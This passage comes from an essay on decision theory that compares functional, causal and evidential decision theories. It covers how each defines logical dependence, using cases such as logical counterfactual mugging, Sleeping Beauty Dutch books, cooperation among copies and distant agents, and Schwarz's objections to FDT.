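| Leave arrows, forget downstream facts | burns it | keeps the $10 |

*Operationalizing FDT* considers only the two versions that forget. It says that the version that cuts arrows keeps the money and the version that leaves them in place burns it, which matches the first column. Both columns represent the same proof, so an agent that leaves the arrows in place needs a definition of dependence that determines which column is right. An agent that cuts arrows and forgets gets the same answer in both columns.

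The essay doesn't choose between these two versions but describes several ways to resolve the problem. One is to deny that the situation could arise. In ordinary XOR blackmail, the agent learns the "exactly one" claim from a letter, but under the essay's procedure, the agent doesn't update on observations. Without a letter, it is hard to see how the agent could deduce the claim unless burning the money really were upstream of dying. One could object that judgements about the right choice shouldn't depend on whether a conceivable case turns out to be impossible.

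Someone with strong evidential intuitions could burn the $10. Someone who thinks the agent should keep it could say that burning it doesn't cause the agent to live, which is the reason for cutting the arrows. Or they could say that, before the agent found the proof, it would have wanted to commit to keeping the money. In a variant of this answer, they could add that the agent's state of knowledge is small and excludes its memories, so the agent was once in the ignorant state in which it would have made that commitment.

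### Logical counterfactual mugging

The do-operator lets the hitchhiker ignore the fact that it is in town, but only because that fact is downstream of its choice. *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* describes a problem in which the fact the agent would need to ignore is not downstream of its choice. Omega, an imaginary and perfectly reliable predictor, computes the 10,000th decimal digit of π. If the digit is odd, Omega gives the agent $10,000, provided that the agent would have paid $100 if the digit had been even. The digit is 8, so Omega asks for the $100.

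Before anyone calculates the digit, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But once the agent has worked out the digit, it refuses if it uses the do-operator. No arrow runs from the agent's choice to a digit of π, so the agent still knows the digit is even when it considers paying, and paying would only lose it $100. To make the agent pay, *Operationalizing FDT* has to add a separate updateless commitment to follow the policy that looked best before the agent knew the digit. *Operationalizing FDT* concedes that this makes its operator less attractive than one that would remove the need for such commitments.

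The rule against updating on observations complicates this verdict. If Omega tossed a coin instead, an agent following the rule would still treat heads and tails as equally likely after seeing the result, so it would pay. With a digit of π, whether the agent should pay depends on how it learned the digit. Reading the digit from a calculator is an observation, but working it out in one's head is a logical argument, and the procedure allows some updating on logical arguments. So it seems the agent should pay in the first case and refuse in the second. *Operationalizing FDT* calls the boundary between observations and logical arguments "arbitrary and ugly", and this example supports that description.

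It is also unclear what Omega predicts. With a coin, Omega can run the agent's code on the input "the coin landed tails". With a digit, *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* has Omega edit the agent's code so that the calculation gives the opposite answer, then run the edited code. One reader objected that the result would depend on how Omega was programmed, so "what you would do if the digit were odd" has no objective answer. The same reader asked whether the agent should also pay if Omega made the offer depend on whether 0 is odd. The reply was that an agent's knowledge of a remote digit is stored in one place and is easy to replace, while its knowledge of whether 1 is even affects everything it does. That difference is a matter of degree, and it doesn't determine when the agent should stop paying.

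The reader later suggested a reason to pay that doesn't require imagining a different π. When the agent's calculation returns "even", the digit may be even, or the agent may be the altered copy inside Omega's prediction. The agent can't tell which, so it should act as if it didn't know the digit. The argument works only if the agent doubts the output of its own reasoning.

According to *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, an agent that had a general policy of paying and wanted to go on endorsing its own rules would need a fixed set of initial probabilities for logical facts, and would have to keep paying even when the digit had become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. An agent loses less by refusing if such offers are rare, and an agent that expects one can commit to paying before doing the calculation.

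### Three copies and a button

The do-operator has a clearer advantage when all the relevant programs are copies of the agent. In the best-of-three problem from *Operationalizing FDT*, someone simulates a deterministic agent three times in identical circumstances. Each copy can press a green button or do nothing. The agent loses $1 for each copy that presses and gets $1,000 if at least two press.

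An FDT agent sets the output of all three copies at once. Pressing is worth 1,000 − 3 = $997 and not pressing is worth nothing, so it presses. A CDT agent supposes that only its own act changes, and it knows that the other two copies act alike. If both of them press, they win the prize without its help, and if neither does, its single press isn't enough. Either way, pressing costs it $1 and gains it nothing, so it doesn't press. All three copies reason this way, so they get nothing.

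A variant removes the charge for pressing but takes away $1 if exactly one copy presses, which is impossible because all three copies do the same thing. A CDT agent still avoids the button unless it is certain that the others will press, because it treats being the only one to press as possible. According to the essay, this is totally unreasonable, but FDT also relies on impossible suppositions, and preferring FDT's is a subjective opinion.

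In the comments, a reader suggested that CDT would do better if each copy could randomize independently. Another reader tested this with a prize of $5. If each copy presses with probability P, the chance that at least two press is 3P² − 2P³, so the expected total is

5(3P² − 2P³) − 3P.

This is highest at P ≈ 0.8873, where it comes to about $2.162. Always pressing gives $2.

Suppose the other two copies press with this probability. Exactly one of them presses 20% of the time, and only then does the third copy's press make a difference, by winning the $5. Pressing therefore adds 0.2 × $5 = $1 on average, which equals its cost, so the expected total is $2.162 whether or not the third copy presses. The reader had miscalculated the total for not pressing as $2.262 and concluded that a CDT agent would abandon the policy. A reply corrected the arithmetic.

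A CDT agent can therefore follow the best policy, but it has no positive reason to. The policy of never pressing is more stable, because a copy that expects the others not to press loses $1 by pressing. The suggestion also depends on independent randomness, which the original problem rules out by making the agent deterministic.

### Counting the copies twice

Treating one choice as the choice of many copies has a drawback, which appears in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers toss a fair coin while Beauty sleeps. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails. During the second waking, she doesn't remember the first. Each time she wakes, they offer her a bet on the coin.

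One common view is that Beauty should update on being awake. The self-indication assumption tells her to favour each possibility in proportion to how many wakings like this one it contains. Tails contains two and heads contains one, so she gives tails a probability of 2/3. If she also follows EDT, she reasons that if she accepts the bet now, she accepts it at every waking, and so collects twice on tails. The two steps combine as follows:

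- the coin alone gives odds of 1 to 1
- updating on being awake makes tails twice as likely as heads
- counting both bets doubles what is at stake on tails
- Beauty therefore bets on tails at odds of up to 4 to 1.

At those odds, she is willing to lose $20 on heads in order to win $5 per waking on tails:

1/3 × (−20) + 2/3 × 2 × 5 = 0.

Before the coin toss, the same policy is worth 1/2 × (−20) + 1/2 × 2 × 5 = −$5. She counted the extra waking under tails twice, once in her beliefs and once in her choice. An FDT agent makes the same mistake if it updates, because it also chooses its output for every waking at once. A CDT agent can update without making this mistake, because it counts only the current bet. It values that bet at 1/3 × (−20) + 2/3 × 5, or about −$3.33, and refuses it.

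This mistake makes Beauty exploitable. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* gives a pair of bets, adapted from Briggs, that guarantee her a loss with the following amounts. On Sunday, before the toss, Beauty accepts a bet that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. At each waking, she accepts one that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. Each bet looks favourable when she accepts it, but she ends up with 17 − 19 = −$2 on heads and −14 + 6 + 6 = −$2 on tails.

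Evidence about mathematics can cause the same trouble as Sleeping Beauty. In an example of Paul Christiano's, an agent gives a mathematical statement a 50% chance of being true. A calculator that is right 99% of the time then reports that it is true. The universe is so large that many copies of the agent face the same decision, and the agent cares about their winnings as much as its own. The report makes the statement 99 times as likely to be true as false. There are also 99 times as many copies seeing this report if the statement is true. An agent that counts both factors will bet at odds of 99 × 99, or 9,801 to 1, when 99 to 1 seems right.

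*Operationalizing FDT* therefore forbids updating on observations and accounts for repeated awakenings only through the effects of the choice. Beauty keeps her probability for tails at 1/2, values the $20 bet at −$5 and refuses it. In ordinary cases this rule changes very little, and an agent can still act on what it observes. Suppose an agent sees rain and is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Its decision about what to do on seeing rain has consequences only in the worlds where it sees rain. The other worlds contribute the same amount to both options, so it takes the umbrella just as it would have after updating.

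Even a much weaker kind of updating can lead to bad bets. Conitzer (2017), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, constructs a variant with two Beauties, one who wakes only if there is a white room and one who wakes only if there is a black room. The chance is 1/4 for a white room alone, 1/4 for a black room alone and 1/2 for both. If a Beauty who wakes in the white room only rules out the case where no white room exists, she gives a probability of 2/3 to both rooms existing. If she also assumes that the other Beauty would bet as she does, she again accepts 4 to 1, although the break-even odds in advance are 2 to 1.

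Replacing the rooms with theorems gives a version that involves only logical arguments. Two agents each try to prove a different statement, and each statement independently has a 50% chance of being true. An agent succeeds only if its statement is true, and is then offered a bet that both statements are true. It now gives a probability of 1/2 to both being true, and if it also counts the other agent's bet, it will risk $2 to win $1. But judged in advance, a policy of taking this bet loses 50 cents on average, because there is a 1/2 chance that exactly one agent bets and loses $2, and only a 1/4 chance that both bet and win $1 each. *Operationalizing FDT* allows only some updating on logical arguments but doesn't specify how much. This example shows why the amount is hard to settle, since an agent that never makes such updates can't use what it proves, while one that always makes them can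 fall into the same double counting.

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that Beauty can update after all. If someone offers her all the bets together on Sunday, she can see that they lose money overall and commit to taking only the first. If nobody does, then on waking she thinks tails is more likely, and she has no reason to decide from a point of view she no longer has. It also argues that it would be odd for an agent's beliefs about a coin to depend on its decision theory or on whether it cares about its copies, which is a good reason not to choose beliefs just to get sensible bets.

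But double counting can also distort commitments. Suppose an agent that cares only about giving money to a charity can buy a $10 lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100, and plans to make 1,000 extra copies of itself if it wins. By the self-indication assumption, an agent that finds itself waiting for the result should give winning a probability of 1,001 × 0.01 ÷ (1,001 × 0.01 + 0.99), or 91%. If it judges the plan by that probability, the ticket looks worth $91, even though making copies doesn't affect the draw. An agent that can make itself expect a win this way has a stronger reason to stop updating than to defend its odds.

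### Cooperating with distant agents

Copies that run the same code are an extreme case. Evidential cooperation in large worlds, which Caspar Oesterheld introduced in 2017 as multiverse-wide superrationality, extends the reasoning to agents that are only somewhat alike. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains many agents who reason much as we do but want different things. If we choose to help them get what they want, that is evidence that they are choosing to help us get what we want. *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs* stresses that this cooperation involves no physical interaction. According to the FAQ *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, functional decision theory can support this kind of cooperation as well as EDT can.

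Whether an agent should compromise with distant agents depends on how strongly their choices correlate with its own. Suppose that a million distant agents share our agent's values and another million have different values. Each of them can compromise, which loses 1 unit by its own values and gains 3 units by the other group's. If everyone compromises, each group gains a net 2 million units by its own values.

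Suppose our agent's decision to compromise raises by s the chance that each agent who shares its values will compromise, and by o the chance that each of the others will. Its values lose about 1,000,000 × s, because agents with the same values also give something up, and gain 3,000,000 × o from the others' compromises. Compromising is better if o is more than a third of s. If s and o are both 0.01, the agent's values gain about 20,000 units. If s is 0.9 and o is 0.05, they lose 750,000.

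Therefore, neither the size of o alone nor the number of distant agents settles the matter. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that agents may well be much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't, which would make s much larger than o. He suggests that evidential cooperation may therefore give no practical guidance, at least to humans and early AI systems. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists research on the subject from 2017 to 2025 in its *Overview*, but says the subject is not currently one of its research priorities.

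This use of logical dependence is more demanding than the prisoner's dilemma, where the agent only needs to know which side of a threshold one opponent is on. Here it needs to compare two average correlations across agents whose code and choices it will never see. It can't make that comparison using a definition that recognizes only exact copies or requires a short proof.

Whether the do-operator should cut incoming arrows also depends on how the theory uses logical dependence. Distant agents are unlikely to compute our agent's decision function, so if their choices correlate with its own, the cause is probably upstream, such as similar arguments or a similar evolutionary history. Cutting the incoming arrows would remove those correlations, so *Operationalizing FDT* suggests that an operator that leaves the arrows in place is more likely to favour distant cooperation. But an agent using that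 operator also burns the $10 in logical XOR blackmail if the link lies upstream. The essay describes distant cooperation as appealing but leaves open which operator to use.

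## Can a decision theory do without logical dependence?

The do-operator works on a graph of logical facts, and nobody knows how to derive that graph from the programs alone. Several writers have therefore looked for ways to make good decisions without such a graph. Some keep the probabilities and drop the graph's arrows, some change what the agent supposes about itself, and some think causal decision theory was already correct.

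### Conditioning from an early state of knowledge

Updateless evidential decision theory tells the agent to go back to an early state of knowledge, before it knew its own output or its opponent's. From there, it works out how much utility to expect if it follows each policy, then follows the best one. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, write the value of an action a as

E(u | on seeing o, I do a),

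where u is utility, o is what the agent observes, and the expectation uses the agent's original probabilities. The agent needs a joint distribution over its choice and everything that affects its utility, but no arrows.

An agent that chooses one action at a time can coordinate badly with itself. Suppose it presses either a red or a green button on each of two attempts. It forgets the first press before the second, but it always knows which attempt it is on. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it presses red on the other attempt, red has an expected value of $4 and green $2, so it presses red. A second version of the theory avoids this by choosing the whole policy at once.

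An agent that follows updateless EDT pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker and refuses to pay in XOR blackmail. Because the agent never updates, it also avoids the double counting that *Operationalizing FDT* describes.

The best argument for doing without logical dependence concerns agents that are similar but not identical. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* points out that real programs can only approximate an ideal decision theory, and will usually do so in different ways. Suppose two programs each follow the ideal theory's recommendation 95% of the time, with independent errors, and the agent initially assigns a 50% chance to the ideal theory recommending cooperation. The programs then match 90.5% of the time. An agent that conditions on its own choice values cooperating at about 2.7 and defecting at about 1.4, so it cooperates. An agent that intervenes on its own program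 doesn't change the other one, because the two approximations are different functions. The other program's chance of cooperating stays at 50%, so the agent values defecting at 3 and cooperating at 1.5, and it defects.

The intervening agent could instead imagine setting the output of the ideal theory, which lies upstream of both programs. That would restore cooperation, but the post leaves open whether the agent would really have this effect or only be pretending to.

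### What the arrows were for

Conditioning can also pick up correlations that the agent should ignore. The original smoking lesion problem was a poor test of this because it breaks down when everyone follows EDT. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* repairs it with robots. Half of them like smoking and gain 10 from it, while the rest lose 1. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers and destroys them all, whether or not they smoke, and every robot values being destroyed at −100. The robots act on their own preferences, but their beliefs contain no information about which kind they are.

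A smoke-lover that follows CDT smokes and gains 10. One that follows EDT treats smoking as evidence that it is on the list. Suppose all the robots smoke at random 1% of the time. If the EDT smoke-lovers smoked freely, almost every smoker would be a smoke-lover, so smoking would be worth about −90 and abstaining at least −50. The EDT smoke-lovers therefore smoke only about 1.5% of the time. At that rate, 60% of smokers are smoke-lovers, and both options are worth −50. Deciding from an earlier state of knowledge doesn't help, because the robots already know nothing about their own type.

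A reader replied with different payoffs, under which the EDT robot does better than the CDT robot. According to the post itself, a robot so ignorant of its own preferences is badly designed. So the example shows that dropping the arrows can make an agent do worse, but not how often it would.

Updateless EDT also needs someone to choose the early state, and this choice helps determine which decisions count as linked, as the arrows did. In the earlier example, two programs share only a first step, checking whether a large number is prime. If the agent's early state leaves out the answer, the two choices are correlated and the agent cooperates. If the early state includes it, the choices are uncorrelated and the agent defects. *CDT EDT UDT* describes a related change of mind. Its author had assumed that updateless and counterfactual reasoning were separate problems, so that every hard case could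 be blamed on the difficulty of being updateless, but came to think this was very likely wrong.

### Would an updateless agent rewrite itself?

Demski and colleagues ask whether an updateless agent would want to replace its own decision theory. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them. CDT doesn't tile in Newcomb's problem, since a CDT agent that expects to face a predictor would prefer to become an agent that takes only one box.

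Demski and colleagues' simplest theorem covers the version of updateless EDT that chooses a whole policy at once. It assumes that utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. Any policy that includes self-rewriting then has the same value as one that behaves identically without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. They find this unsatisfying because a realistic agent can't settle every future choice in one calculation.

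For the version that chooses one action at a time, they prove the same conclusion from five assumptions:

- Each self-modification changes only one of the agent's responses and can't force another self-modification.
- Making a modification is worth as much as simply behaving that way.
- The agent knows that it will follow its decision rule, though not which actions the rule will select.
- The agent's separate choices don't create coordination problems like the one with the buttons.
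- The agent expects its future best choice to be worth at least as much as if it already knew what that choice was.

They compare the last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They also call all these results mathematical sketches.

The theorems take the agent's original probabilities as given, much as FDT takes its graph as given. For mathematical facts, those probabilities would have to come from something like a logical inductor, whose early probabilities are arbitrary.

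Demski and colleagues use a coin-toss example to show when an updateless agent should act on what it has learned. The coin's bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely, and the agent sees some practice tosses. Omega then tosses the coin once more. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega pays the agent $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. If Omega's prediction takes the practice tosses as given, the agent should use them too, and pay only if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should always pay. So the agent should act on what it has learned unless something else in the problem responds to what it would have done without that knowledge.

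Extending this rule to mathematics requires deciding what counts as an observation when an agent merely thinks for longer. Demski and colleagues suggest treating the agent's entire list of beliefs as the observation. A logical inductor can't assign probabilities to statements about such a long list, so they turn to an unpublished modification by Sam Eisenstat. They conjecture that this modification, with some further conditions, would be enough for a tiling theorem. Until someone proves this, updateless EDT depends on an unfinished theory of logical uncertainty.

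### Denying that there is anything to define

Jessica Taylor's post *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* begins with a robot that learns its source code is A and then takes action X. Later it runs A and confirms that A outputs X. The robot had felt able to take action Y, but a world in which A outputs Y is contradictory. Taylor offers two ways to avoid reasoning about such a world.

On the simpler view, counterfactual nonrealism, there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y. The robot was just uncertain about its action and could use that uncertainty to choose. In the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, it can prove what each option yields, so it cooperates, as proof-based UDT does.

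Once the robot knows that it cooperated, every implication that begins "if I defected" is true, including "if I defected, I got 5". The robot can no longer use these implications to explain why cooperating was right, and an observer with more computing power could never have used them. Taylor regards this relativism as the main problem because it makes it hard for one agent to judge another's choices. The approach also does badly against a near copy. Without a proof that the programs match, cooperating guarantees only 0 and defecting guarantees 1, so an agent that maximizes its guaranteed payoff defects.

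A reader suggested replacing the implications with conditional probabilities, treated as basic instead of calculated as ratios, and claimed this could avoid both the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge. It would also let the agent use a 90% match rate, but the proposal leaves open where the conditional probabilities come from.

### Supposing that the code was different

Taylor prefers her other proposal, policy-dependent source code. Under this proposal, the robot's code is A, but if it had taken Y, its code would have been some other program, B, that outputs Y. This supposition is consistent even with a proof that A outputs X, so the agent doesn't need to play chicken with the universe.

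In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent whose code is A, a program that cooperates, now asks what would happen if its code were B, a program that defects. The answer depends on where the opponent came from. If the opponent was made by copying the agent, it would also be running B, so both would defect and the agent would get 1. If two programmers wrote A independently, the opponent might still be running A, and the agent would then get 5 by defecting. Yudkowsky and Soares would treat both opponents alike, just as they treat calculators alike even when species on opposite sides of the universe built them. With policy-dependent source code, the answer can differ between the two opponents, because the agent must imagine a different history for its own code.

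The proposal also doesn't specify which program B is. It could be A with a single exception for this game, or a completely different program. If the opponent is an edited version of the agent, the agent has to decide how the edits would have applied to B.

A reader objected that worlds containing B might be very unlike the real one. Suppose an agent has taken the $10 many times in a repeated five-and-ten problem. To consider taking the $5, it must imagine being a program that takes the $5 despite that experience. If a tenth of the worlds that produce such programs pay extremely well, the agent might keep taking the $5 about one time in ten, in the hope of being a program in one of those worlds. The reader admitted that this argument was loose. Taylor replied that a logical counterfactual requires imagining a perfect maximizer taking the $5, which is even stranger. She also thought the difficulty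 resembled the smoking lesion, because the agent treats its choice as evidence about how it came to exist. That seems right, so her proposal shares some of EDT's problems.

### Forgetting one's own choice

Another reader of *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* distinguished reasoning that tolerates contradictions from reasoning that removes them beforehand. For example, someone asking what would have happened if a vase had not broken can first delete the fact that it broke. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (Chris Leong, 2019) applies this method to an agent's knowledge of itself. The agent erases what it knows about its choice, lists the consistent ways the world might be, and picks the option that does best among them.

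In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, an agent facing a perfect predictor forgets its choice and that it can see the million. The remaining possible agents either take one box and get $1,000,000 or take both and get $1,000. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent forgets everything about itself except that it takes the $5 with some probability p. Its expected payoff is then 5p + 10(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0. Forgetting that it maximizes utility removes the spurious reasoning without needing exploration.

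When an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it erases its knowledge of its own output but remembers that the other program is a copy. Either both cooperate or both defect, so it cooperates. If it instead faces the program that computes a digit of π, and someone has told it that the two outputs match, remembering the match again leaves only two possible worlds, and it wrongly cooperates. The agent therefore has to erase the match when it faces the π program but keep it when it faces its copy.

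Leong accepts that dependence is partly a matter of what the agent knows. He imagines two people choosing between A and B. A predictor tells the first person that the second will choose A, and tells the second that both will make the same choice. The first person treats the second's choice as fixed, while the second treats the first's choice as linked to their own. Leong concludes that logical counterfactuals are more about a person's knowledge of the world than about the world itself.

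This explains well why different agents can draw different graphs, but it doesn't specify what an agent should erase. Leong describes the agent as running, in every process subjunctively linked to it, another function with "certain as of yet unstated similarities" to its own. That assumes the agent can already identify the linked processes. He calls the scheme informal, and says that the agent doesn't face a decision problem if no erasure leaves it with consistent options.

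### Following a third program

The reader of *Logical Correlation* who denied that programs control one another thought they could coordinate through a shared contract. Two programs read each other's code and find a third program, the contract, that both could follow. The contract is "signed" once they agree to follow it, and they then do whatever it outputs. The reader thought an agent might follow many contracts at once, including social norms, each weakly influencing its decisions.

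In the prisoner's dilemma, the contract might calculate which pair of actions is best for both players and assign cooperation to both. The two programs can otherwise be completely different, so nobody has to measure how similar they are. The dependence is exact because both choices come from a single calculation.

But the agent still has to decide whether to follow the contract. If the other program will follow it regardless, the agent should break it and earn 5. It should comply only if the other program would otherwise have refused, which is a counterfactual about the other program. Programs that can read each other's code can sometimes settle this by proof, as FairBot does, but distant agents that never see each other's code would have to guess which contracts the others follow and how the others' compliance varies with their own.

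### When do two systems compute the same function?

The contract also assumes that one can tell when two systems run the same program. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* makes a similar assumption in defending Yudkowsky and Soares's definition. It argues that a predictor who models the agent computes the agent's own decision procedure.

Critics object that this treats the function as if it came before the machine. A programmer writing code to square numbers is guided by the function, but evolution wasn't guided by a decision function when it produced brains, so any function we assign to a brain only describes what the brain does. Defenders reply that FDT needs no backward causation and doesn't claim that the function changes the predictor's model. The agent only needs to know that the outputs agree. This answers the worry about causation, but leaves open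 which description to use. Suppose two machines always print the same digit, but 1 means "cooperate" on one and "defect" on the other. They compute the same function if we read their outputs as digits, but opposite functions if we read them as choices. An agent that knows what the digits mean on each machine can choose correctly under either description, but it relies on how the outputs correspond, not on whether the machines compute "the same" function.

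The input to the decision function also matters. A predictor in Newcomb's problem might never model the agent, but look at its last 100 choices and expect one-boxing if it took one box more than half the time. According to one defence of FDT, all those choices came from the same decision function, so the agent should take one box now. According to the same defence, an agent could exploit this predictor by taking one box in just over half its games, for an average close to $1,000,500. Such an agent gives different outputs in different games, so its present choice doesn't determine its past ones. Whether they depend on the same logical fact is determined by whether the input includes the number of the game, and the definition leaves that open.

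### Schwarz's case against FDT

These disputes matter less to philosophers who doubt that an agent needs logical dependence at all. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, thinks FDT gives "insane" advice. Suppose you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you will never be in such a position again. Under FDT, refusing may be the right choice, because people who refuse are less likely to face blackmail. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so you can no longer avoid it.

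One defender answered that an agent following FDT pays if the demand is small enough and the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes. If ruin costs $1,000,000 and the blackmailer always targets people who would pay, the agent refuses a $1 demand only if she targets fewer than one in a million of those who wouldn't. Schwarz accepted that the answer depends on the blackmailer's reliability, but said that some possible blackmailer is reliable enough for the agent to refuse. He conceded that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

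Defenders of FDT say that FDT agents end up richer. Schwarz thinks this depends on how one measures success. Among people who already face the blackmailer, those who pay do better. FDT agents do better on average partly because they face different problems, and they would do worse in a world that punished them for being FDT agents.

In Schwarz's example Procreation, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes his father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT, and he would rather exist miserably than not exist. If FDT recommended having no children, he probably wouldn't exist, so FDT tells him to have them. Some readers replied that the story is inconsistent, because each father would need the same reason as his son, and so on forever. Another said that the father's existence was not at stake in the same way, so the two decisions were not linked. Schwarz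 answered that the man only has reason to believe the decisions were linked, and that CDT and EDT handle the case without paradox. The replies weaken the link between father and son, but FDT has no way to calculate how much of it remains.

Schwarz has three further objections to FDT's counterfactuals:

- In proofs by contradiction, mathematicians accept anything that follows from an impossible supposition. If FDT's suppositions work in the same way, every outcome would follow from every choice.
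- An agent that supposes its function gives a different output, while staying certain of basic arithmetic, no longer has coherent probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that they can adapt a theorem of James Joyce's, which derives expected utility from constraints on preferences, but that theorem requires coherence.
- If FDT gave a different output in one problem, its outputs in other problems might also change. An agent could then choose an act because a different act would be useful elsewhere.

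The twin prime example partly answers the first objection, since mathematicians can also reason selectively from a false conjecture. The second objection is less damaging for agents with limited computation, whose probabilities are rarely coherent anyway, but such agents then can't rely on Joyce's theorem. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a separate node for each input, which avoids the third objection by holding the other outputs fixed but doesn't explain why they would stay fixed. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein argue that a theory for agents embedded in their environments needs impossible suppositions. Schwarz disagrees, saying that standard versions of CDT evaluate ordinary options without them.

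### Keeping causal decision theory

Schwarz proposes getting the benefits of cooperation by changing what the agent wants. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, an agent that cares equally about both players adds their earnings together. Cooperating then gives 6 instead of 5 if the other player cooperates, and 5 instead of 2 if the other player defects. A CDT agent with these values therefore cooperates regardless of how the two programs are related. A defender of FDT objected that this blurs the difference between goals and strategies. The proposal also doesn't help an agent that cares only about its own earnings.

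An agent that doesn't use logical dependence can make advance commitments instead. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* proposes reading FDT itself as a theory of what to commit to, which might end the stalemate over what is rational at the moment of choice. If someone plans to copy a CDT agent tomorrow, the agent can commit today to cooperate with the copy, and the copy will inherit that commitment. The agent can then expect a payoff of 3 instead of 1, using only causal knowledge.

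But commitments don't help when the copy already exists. Committing then has no effect on whether the copy commits, so CDT rejects it for the same reason it rejects cooperating. The agent also needs a way to bind itself. Schwarz discusses in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* how some forms of CDT allow a plan that is rational to choose but not to carry out.

A reader of *On Functional Decision Theory* gave a practical example. Three identical autopilots send commands to a circuit that follows the majority, so that a fault in one can't endanger the plane. An autopilot that follows CDT reasons that the other two will agree whatever it does. Unless one of them has failed, every command looks equally good, so it has no basis for steering. Schwarz suggested having each autopilot decide as though the others weren't there. That would work, but the designers know this because they know that the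 three programs give the same output. Schwarz also considered three human pilots voting on whether to continue. He found CDT's apparent advice "perplexing" at first glance and agreed that the problem would be fairly easy to set up.

### What still needs a definition?

| Approach | What the agent still needs to know |
|---|---|
| Updateless EDT | which early probabilities to use |
| Counterfactual nonrealism | what it can prove, or conditional probabilities where it has no proof |
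| Policy-dependent source code | which program would have replaced its own, and who else would run it |
| Forgetting | which facts to erase |
| Shared contract | whether the other program would comply if it didn't |
| CDT with commitments | what its commitment will cause |

CDT is the only approach here that removes the need for a definition altogether, and a selfish agent that follows it earns 1 against an existing copy of itself. Nonrealism comes close when short proofs are available, but it can't handle a near copy without probabilities from another source. The other approaches move the problem of defining logical dependence elsewhere.

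Replacing the problem of defining logical dependence with another problem can still be progress if the new one is easier to investigate. A program's history is a matter of ordinary cause and effect, so an agent can often find out whether someone copied its code. It can also test its probabilities against finished games. It has more difficulty checking a choice of what to erase, or a claim about what another program would do if the agent broke a contract, because it never sees the outcome of the option it rejects.
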